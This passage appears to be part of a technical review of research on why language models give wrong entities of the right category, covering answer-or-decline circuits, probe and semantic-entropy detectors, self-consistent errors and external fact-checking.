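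Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a sharper separation between detecting invented entities and declining to answer in Gemma 2 2B. A probe distinguished invented entities, such as the country of Norlandia, from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. But when they added a direction that distinguished the two groups equally well, the model declined less often and invented more. The directions for detecting invented entities were also nearly perpendicular to the one that produced refusals. This angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because they found similar angles even for behaviours that are easy to steer.

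A model can therefore register that a name is unfamiliar and answer anyway. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), the Bielik family of Polish language models wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes, although a probe could identify the invented names almost perfectly from the models' internal states. Under the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B declined to answer in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes, 28 of 42 obscure real ones and 7 of 42 well-known ones. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) also found one group of models that often decline to describe people they don't recognise, and another that always produces a confident biography. Recognising the name is evidently not the only factor in whether a model states its guess.

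### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer or decline without assuming that it depends on familiar names. They measured it at the final-token position:

margin = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any declining token

Declining tokens are those that begin replies such as "I don't know" or "Unfortunately", and answering tokens are all the others. A margin of zero or more counts as a preference for answering. Across the experiments, this measure matched what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time.

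Suppose that after the question about Curie, the logits are 5 for "Kraków", 4.5 for "Warsaw" and 4 for "Unfortunately". The margin between the highest answer logit and the logit for "Unfortunately" is 1, so the model answers "Kraków", which is wrong. If "Warsaw" and "Kraków" swapped logits, the answer would be correct, but the margin would still be 1. The margin would also be 1 if "radium" had the highest logit, at 5. It measures how strongly the logits favor answering over declining, regardless of which answer has the highest logit.

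Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. On average, the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

To find which attention heads and MLP layers affect the margin, they multiplied each one's output by an adjustable factor between 0 and 1. They trained the factors to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to move all the factors towards 1 and, in a separate run, towards 0. The heads and layers whose factors resisted this pressure make up the *Commit-Abstain Circuit*, which contained a median of 5.2% of all heads and MLP layers.

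The parts that promote answering tended to come earlier than the parts that promote declining. In every model, more than twice as many answering parts as declining parts had appeared by 60–70% of the way through the layers, and the numbers became nearly equal only near the end. Even when the model eventually declined, the contributions to the margin favoured answering until about 80% of the way through, then turned sharply against it. When the model answered an unanswerable question, this late correction was too weak to make it decline.

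Strengthening the two groups gave further evidence of this imbalance. Multiplying the output of the answer-promoting parts by 10 nearly eliminated refusals of answerable questions, but the models still answered many unanswerable ones even when the output of the decline-promoting parts was multiplied by as much as 1,000.

Removing the answer-promoting parts caused far more switches from declining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%), even though it should make a model decline more. The selection method may explain this. It picks parts that raise the margin more, or lower it less, for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, so a selected part could still lower the margin for both. The labels are therefore a better guide to how the parts help distinguish the two kinds of question than to whether they consistently push the model toward answering or declining.

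Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network to decide when to answer, using the separate contributions of the circuit's parts. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than a rule based on the sign of the margin. It also cut the share of answerable questions that the models would decline from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network trained on randomly chosen parts outside the circuit scored 69.4%, so the gain doesn't come from the extra training alone. An existing detector that uses the model's full internal states averaged 79.2%, so the circuit isn't the only useful source of information for this decision.

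These experiments mostly don't test forgotten facts. One benchmark uses questions with no definite answer, such as questions about the future. The other two supply text that may lack the information needed to answer. The question of where Curie was born is answerable, so a model that replied "Kraków" would count as having correctly decided to answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address wrong answers to answerable questions. The same circuit plausibly also acts when a model has forgotten a fact, but they did not show this.

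### Is the decision specific to right-schema errors?

The evidence suggests that this decision works like a general gate on whether the model answers at all. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default in a chat, and they must be suppressed before it can answer correctly about Michael Jordan. Neither mechanism checks whether the best guess belongs to the right category.

The gate may share parts with the mechanism for refusing harmful requests. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared questions that a model should decline because it can't know the answer with requests that it should decline for safety. They paired each with a similar question that the model should answer, and measured how the model's internal states differed within each pair. At the layer where the differences for the two types of refusal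 were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70–0.79 across six models. Differences specific to each type became prominent mainly in the later layers.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found a much smaller overlap in Qwen3-4B, with a cosine similarity of 0.19 between the most effective directions for abstention and refusal. The difference may come partly from the prompts. Son and colleagues matched the two kinds of request by topic, such as somebody's phone number, whereas Itai and colleagues compared ordinary factual questions with harmful instructions. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence from Aaliyan (2026) that the two behaviours don't depend on the same dominant direction.

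Still, even a small overlap can have an effect. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, and it expressed uncertainty. After they subtracted the direction for safety refusals, it named Emily Lacey, an actress who doesn't exist. The intervention was unrelated to films or actors, but it produced a right-schema error.

The wording of a question already favours answers of the right category, so when a model guesses instead of declining, its guess will usually have the right schema. Making a model decline less often could therefore increase right-schema errors more than other errors, even without any particular connection to them. None of these experiments counted the categories of the wrong answers, so they can't show how much more.

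The gate may also influence which right-schema errors remain. If a model declines mainly when it doesn't recognise a name, it will avoid many guesses about people like Michael Batkin but still give wrong answers about people like Andrej Karpathy. Cheang and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a model to refuse on unassociated hallucinations. A model that was better at recognising unfamiliar names would make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them would be about subjects it knows something about.

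## Detecting a wrong entity of the right category

When a model names Marie Curie's birthplace, a good detector should give "Kraków" a higher error score than "Warsaw". A high AUROC on a large set of questions doesn't guarantee this, because a detector can also achieve one by giving higher error scores to answers to hard questions.

Suppose a model correctly answers 450 of 500 questions about national capitals but only 50 of 500 about the birthplaces of little-known people. A detector ignores the answers and gives every birthplace an error score of 1 and every capital a score of 0. If we draw one wrong and one correct answer at random, the wrong one scores higher in 81% of cases, ties in 18%, and scores lower in 1%. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90. Within each category, however, it is only 0.5.

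A detector can also score above chance by noticing only answers of the wrong category. If half of a model's errors were like "radium" and half like "Kraków", such a detector would have an AUROC of 0.75 and would miss every right-schema error.

A *matched-control test* removes both shortcuts by comparing correct and wrong answers that share a relation and a category and whose subjects are about equally popular. Both of these detectors would score 0.5 on it. A detector that passed would be responding to whether the specific is right. To count as a signature of right-schema errors, it would also have to distinguish those errors from answers in the wrong category.

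### Shortcuts in existing tests

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that shortcuts of this kind account for much of detectors' reported success. A detector can predict errors from the topic alone if the model is better at science than at history, or from the question format, since yes-or-no questions are easier to guess than open ones. Some datasets also have incomplete answer lists. One lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so any other correct field counts as a hallucination.

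To estimate how much of a detector's performance comes from information about the model itself, they subtract the performance that information about the question alone can achieve. In the example with capitals and birthplaces, the result would be zero. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that the contributions of the two kinds of information add up.

A probe can predict errors before the model answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the internal states of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, recorded just after the question. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, which the researchers take as evidence that the probes detect more than the quirks of one dataset. But questions about obscure subjects are hard in most datasets, so a probe that detected only obscurity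 might transfer too.

Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, came closer to a matched control. They had a model paraphrase a true sentence and then change only its object. In one example, the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey became Irish. The same model then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation. Both versions have the same subject and relation, and their objects usually belong to the same category, so knowing which subjects are hard doesn't help tell them apart.

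GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 21.9% of the false sentences and about 4% of the true ones. When it reasoned step by step first, those rates rose to 58.2% and about 11%. It caught over 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies but under 40% of those about people and entertainment. These models are old, and the errors were introduced deliberately. When the researchers blanked out the changed word and had the model fill the gap, it chose the same word only 3.17% of the time, so it probably would not have made most of these mistakes by itself.

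In Gekhman and colleagues' *Inside-Out*, the wrong answers resembled the correct ones even more closely, because the probes ranked answers of the same type to the same question. The probes' success suggests that a model's states contain some information about which specific answer is correct, but ranking two answers is easier than judging one. In the Volvo B58 example, the probe scored both correct answers below one half, so a cutoff of one half would have rejected them.

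### Answer probability and semantic entropy

The simplest detectors use the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. They combine these into one number, often by averaging the logarithms so that long answers aren't penalized for their length, and treat a low value as a sign of error. This method requires only one answer, but it can flag a correct one when the model divides its probability between phrasings such as "Warsaw" and "the city of Warsaw". It also misses wrong answers to which the model gives a high probability, which is why it did no better than guessing on Cheang and colleagues' associated hallucinations.

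*Semantic entropy*, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, addresses the first weakness by comparing meanings instead of wordings:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically five to ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, according to a second language model.
3. Let p(c) be the share of answers in group c, and compute

semantic entropy = − sum over groups of p(c) log p(c)

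Suppose ten samples contain "Kraków" five times, "the city of Kraków" once, "Lublin" three times and "Warsaw" once. Grouped by meaning, the answers have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is about 1.30 bits. It would be zero if all ten samples named Kraków, but also if all ten named Warsaw, so semantic entropy cannot distinguish a model that always gives the right answer from one that always gives the same wrong answer.

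### Errors that the model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They call an error *self-consistent* if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's most likely answer, and that answer is wrong. For four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions, they tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROCs:

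| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy could hardly have done better on the self-consistent errors, because their entropy is about zero by definition. They can tie with correct answers but almost never score higher. If a model answered consistently on 80% of the questions it got right and varied its answers on the other 20%, the AUROC would be 0.40.

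The probes also did worse, which is more informative because it doesn't follow from the definition of self-consistent errors. These errors seem to resemble correct answers inside the model as well as in its output, much as associated hallucinations do.

In tests of nine models of different sizes, larger models made far fewer errors that varied across repeated answers, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Checking whether a model's answers agree may therefore become a less useful way to detect errors as models improve. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that reasoning also makes a model's errors more consistent. It cites a result by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of difficult science questions even when its agreement score exceeded 0.8.

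Common misconceptions are a likely source of such errors. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, compared with 0.77–0.92 for probes. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that several detectors' scores depended more on whether the model gave the same answer across prompts than on whether the answer was right. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tested models that generate text by gradually denoising it, and in those models, at least, subject popularity does not seem to explain which errors stay consistent.

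Tan and colleagues' own remedy relies on different models making different mistakes. Of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same errors consistently. They give the first model's answer to a second model, train a probe on the second model's states, and combine the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

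They choose the weight λ on separate validation data. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best λ was 1, which ignores the first model's probe. This makes the method look more like consulting another source than reading the first model's states better.

### Probes that flag entities in long texts

In the simplest kind of probe, the error score is σ(w · h + b), where h is the model's state at some token, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. A probe learns whatever best separates its examples, which may not be correctness. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) warns that answer length and phrasing can reveal which answers are wrong. When it balanced the training labels so that the answer's text alone did not predict correctness, probes transferred better to new datasets. This suggests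 that models encode some general information about correctness.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used probes to flag names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They first needed texts in which every entity had a label:

1. Have a model write long answers to prompts about topics such as biographies, court cases and medical research.
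2. Have Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the entities and search the web for each one.
3. Label an entity as supported only if it is real and also correct in its context. Label everything else, including entities that Claude could not verify, as hallucinated.
4. Train a probe to predict these labels from the writing model's states, and score each entity by its highest-scoring token. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the last digits may be wrong.

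The condition in the third step makes a real city in the wrong place count as an error, just as an invented town does. However, the labels are noisy. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into passages based on Wikipedia, the procedure caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

They compared a linear probe and a stronger version, which also trains small additions to the model's weights, with three measures of uncertainty. For long texts, they adapted semantic entropy by sampling ten continuations from just before each entity. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

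| Detector | Long factual texts | Medical answers | Short trivia answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Stronger probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The stronger probe also did best on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and on long texts it reached 0.87–0.90 on Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. The trivia figures are probably too optimistic, because the test kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. This removes borderline cases and lets a probe succeed by detecting which subjects the model has learned about. The long texts also lack matched controls, since they cover many relations and include both famous and obscure subjects.

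Two other results suggest that the probes don't detect anything specific to right-schema errors. The probes worked on mathematics problems, which contain no entities to get wrong. They also worked nearly as well on texts by other models, with AUROCs typically 0.02–0.04 lower. A probe applied to another model's text has no access to the states in which that model retrieved the wrong name, so it cannot be detecting a trace of the failed retrieval.

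AUROC also makes the probes seem more practical than they are. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported entities, the stronger probe catches about 72% of the hallucinated ones in Llama 3.3 70B's long texts. If 100 of the 1,000 entities in a text were wrong, the probe would flag about 72 of them and 90 of the correct ones, so more than half its warnings would be false alarms.

In another test, Llama 3.3 70B stopped and declined to answer whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. The share of short factual questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9%, and correct ones from about 21% to 10%.

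The method has most difficulty with false connections between real entities. One flagged phrase concerned someone's election to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946. The academy and the year are both real, so there may be no single entity to mark as wrong. A later paper, *Features as Rewards* (2026), also uses probes to guide corrections. It trains some probes to find and classify hallucinated entities as the model writes, and others to grade the model's attempts to correct or retract them.

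### Sparse autoencoder features

The states that a probe reads mix many kinds of information, so even a successful probe may not reveal what kind of error it has found. Sparse autoencoder features could help if some were active only for particular errors. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, searched for such features in Gemma 2 9B:

1. In each layer, measure how far the features lie from their average for correct answers. The gap between wrong and correct answers grew sharply in layers 23–35.
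2. In these layers, calculate how much each feature favours the wrong answer over the correct one, and keep the 100 features with the largest effect.
3. Train a classifier to recognise hallucinations from these 100 features.

The second step applies direct logit attribution to individual features:

contribution = feature's activity × feature's direction · (output direction of the wrong answer − output direction of the correct answer)

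The classifier had an AUROC of 0.93 on questions like those in its training data, compared with 0.84 for the best competing method. Its advantage nearly disappeared on trivia questions, where it scored 0.80 and the competing method scored 0.79 (one passage of the appendix gives the classifier's trivia score as 0.84).

Chen and colleagues also describe four features that seem to correspond to particular errors. Two accompany number substitutions. One of these always involves the year 1993, and the other involves shifts such as a date four years too late. The other two features accompany entity replacements, such as Edison for Tesla or Rowling for Tolkien. The researchers chose the features partly because the examples that activated them most were hallucinations, so the selection accounts for some of the strong association between the features and errors.

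The paper calls the features causally responsible for hallucinations but reports no experiment that switches a feature off or strengthens it to see whether the answer changes. Its ablations remove parts of the detection method, not features from the model. Direct logit attribution estimates what a feature adds to the output, but other parts of the model might compensate if the feature were removed. Even if steering a feature changed the answer, that would not show that the model normally relies on it, as later tests of the known-entity features showed.

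The experiment also lacks controls matched for relation and popularity, although Chen and colleagues balanced their main dataset by answer length, error type and question difficulty. A useful control would be questions whose correct answer is "1993" or "Edison". If the features were just as active there, they would represent those answers rather than errors.

Features may be more useful when the correct information is in the prompt. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) used them in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* to detect answers that contradict or go beyond a supplied text, with AUROCs of 0.84–0.90 for two Llama 2 models. The model's states can reflect a mismatch between the text and the answer in that task, but a question about Curie asked on its own provides no text to compare the answer with.

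### The rephrasing test

A different approach is to classify errors by whether rephrasing the question can correct them. In October 2026, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, proposed asking a question again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings but without any hints. If the original answer was wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

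- *Semantic illusion*: at least one variation produces the correct answer.
- *Expressed uncertainty*: no variation produces the correct answer, but at least one produces a response such as "I don't know".
- *Confabulation*: every variation produces a confident wrong answer.

If a model answers "Kraków" to one question but "Warsaw" when asked for Curie's native city, the error is a semantic illusion. If it names a wrong city every time, whether Kraków or another, the error is a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, only for wrong answers that change arbitrarily.

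The test also differs from Tan and colleagues' sampling, which repeats the same prompt. A model could answer "Kraków" 15 times out of 15 to one wording of a question and "Warsaw" to another. The error would then be both self-consistent and a semantic illusion.

Kim and colleagues wrote 30 paraphrases of each question with the help of AI tools. The labels became fairly stable with about ten paraphrases, when their agreement with the labels from all 30 reached about 0.8 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Adding paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit.

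A semantic illusion doesn't necessarily show that the model has stored the fact. Suppose a model knows nothing about a person and picks one of 100 cities at random for each paraphrase. It would have a 26% chance of naming the right city at least once in 30 paraphrases. With a smaller category, such as sports, a lucky guess would be much more likely. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases didn't make the correct answer more probable on average, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses. For the median semantic illusion, only 13% of the paraphrases produced a correct answer in one of the models they tested, and 17% in the other.

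The labels also depend heavily on the instructions. With three instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding a fourth instruction, which invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, changed the shares to 4%, 64% and 32%. In most of the apparent confabulations, therefore, the model would admit uncertainty if the prompt allowed it.

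Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using factual questions and the models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The methods saw only the original questions, not the paraphrases or labels. These are the average results for the seven methods that rely on uncertainty:

| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
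| Missed, three instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, four instructions | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected after detection, three instructions | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Corrected after detection, four instructions | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The methods detected expressed uncertainty best, although Kim and colleagues don't count it as hallucination. A detector can therefore score well on a mixed dataset by finding cases where the model already expresses uncertainty. The 50.4% figure is less certain than it looks, because it covers only the 4% of errors that remained confabulations, and results varied widely between methods. Miss rates also don't account for false alarms, so a method that flagged every answer would have a perfect score.

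The difference in corrections is much larger, partly because semantic illusions are by definition errors that small changes can fix. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations, far more than the other methods did. Among the uncertainty-based detectors, those that used internal states did best on confabulations, which fits the results for probes on self-consistent errors. But this group contained only four methods. Kim and colleagues also didn't record the category of the wrong answers, so "Kraków" and "radium" could each receive any of the labels.

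### Checking against outside records

Internal signals can show at most what the model has stored and how it uses that information. If the training data contained the wrong birthplace, the model's internal states may look the same as they would for a correct answer. Checking the answer against an outside record avoids this limitation.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests detection on questions about scientists that models often get wrong even when they can answer questions about the relevant facts separately. For Llama 3.1 8B, detectors without evidence had AUROCs of 0.53–0.66, while a method that compared the answers with complete and correct profiles of the scientists reached 0.987. The latter score is close to a best case, because in practice someone must first find the right profile, and it may be incomplete.

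Many outside checks are much weaker than a comparison with a full profile. A registry lookup shows only that a code, package or citation exists, so it would have missed most of the wrong medical codes in Born and colleagues' test.

A stronger check uses the contents of the record. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited a real paper to Andrej Karpathy, a search for the title would have confirmed that the paper existed, but only its author list would have revealed the error. The equivalent check compares a medical code's official description with the patient's condition, or a package's documentation with the task. In general, the check has to cover the whole fact, including the subject and the relation. A list of Polish cities confirms that Kraków is a city, but it takes a biography of Curie to show that it's the wrong one.

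Such checks are more expensive than a probe, which adds almost nothing to the cost of generating the text. The web searches in Obeso and colleagues' labelling procedure cost about $0.70 and took about 45 seconds per response. Using a probe to select which entities to look up could reduce the cost. In the example with 1,000 entities, only 162 would be looked up, but 28 of the 100 wrong ones would be missed.
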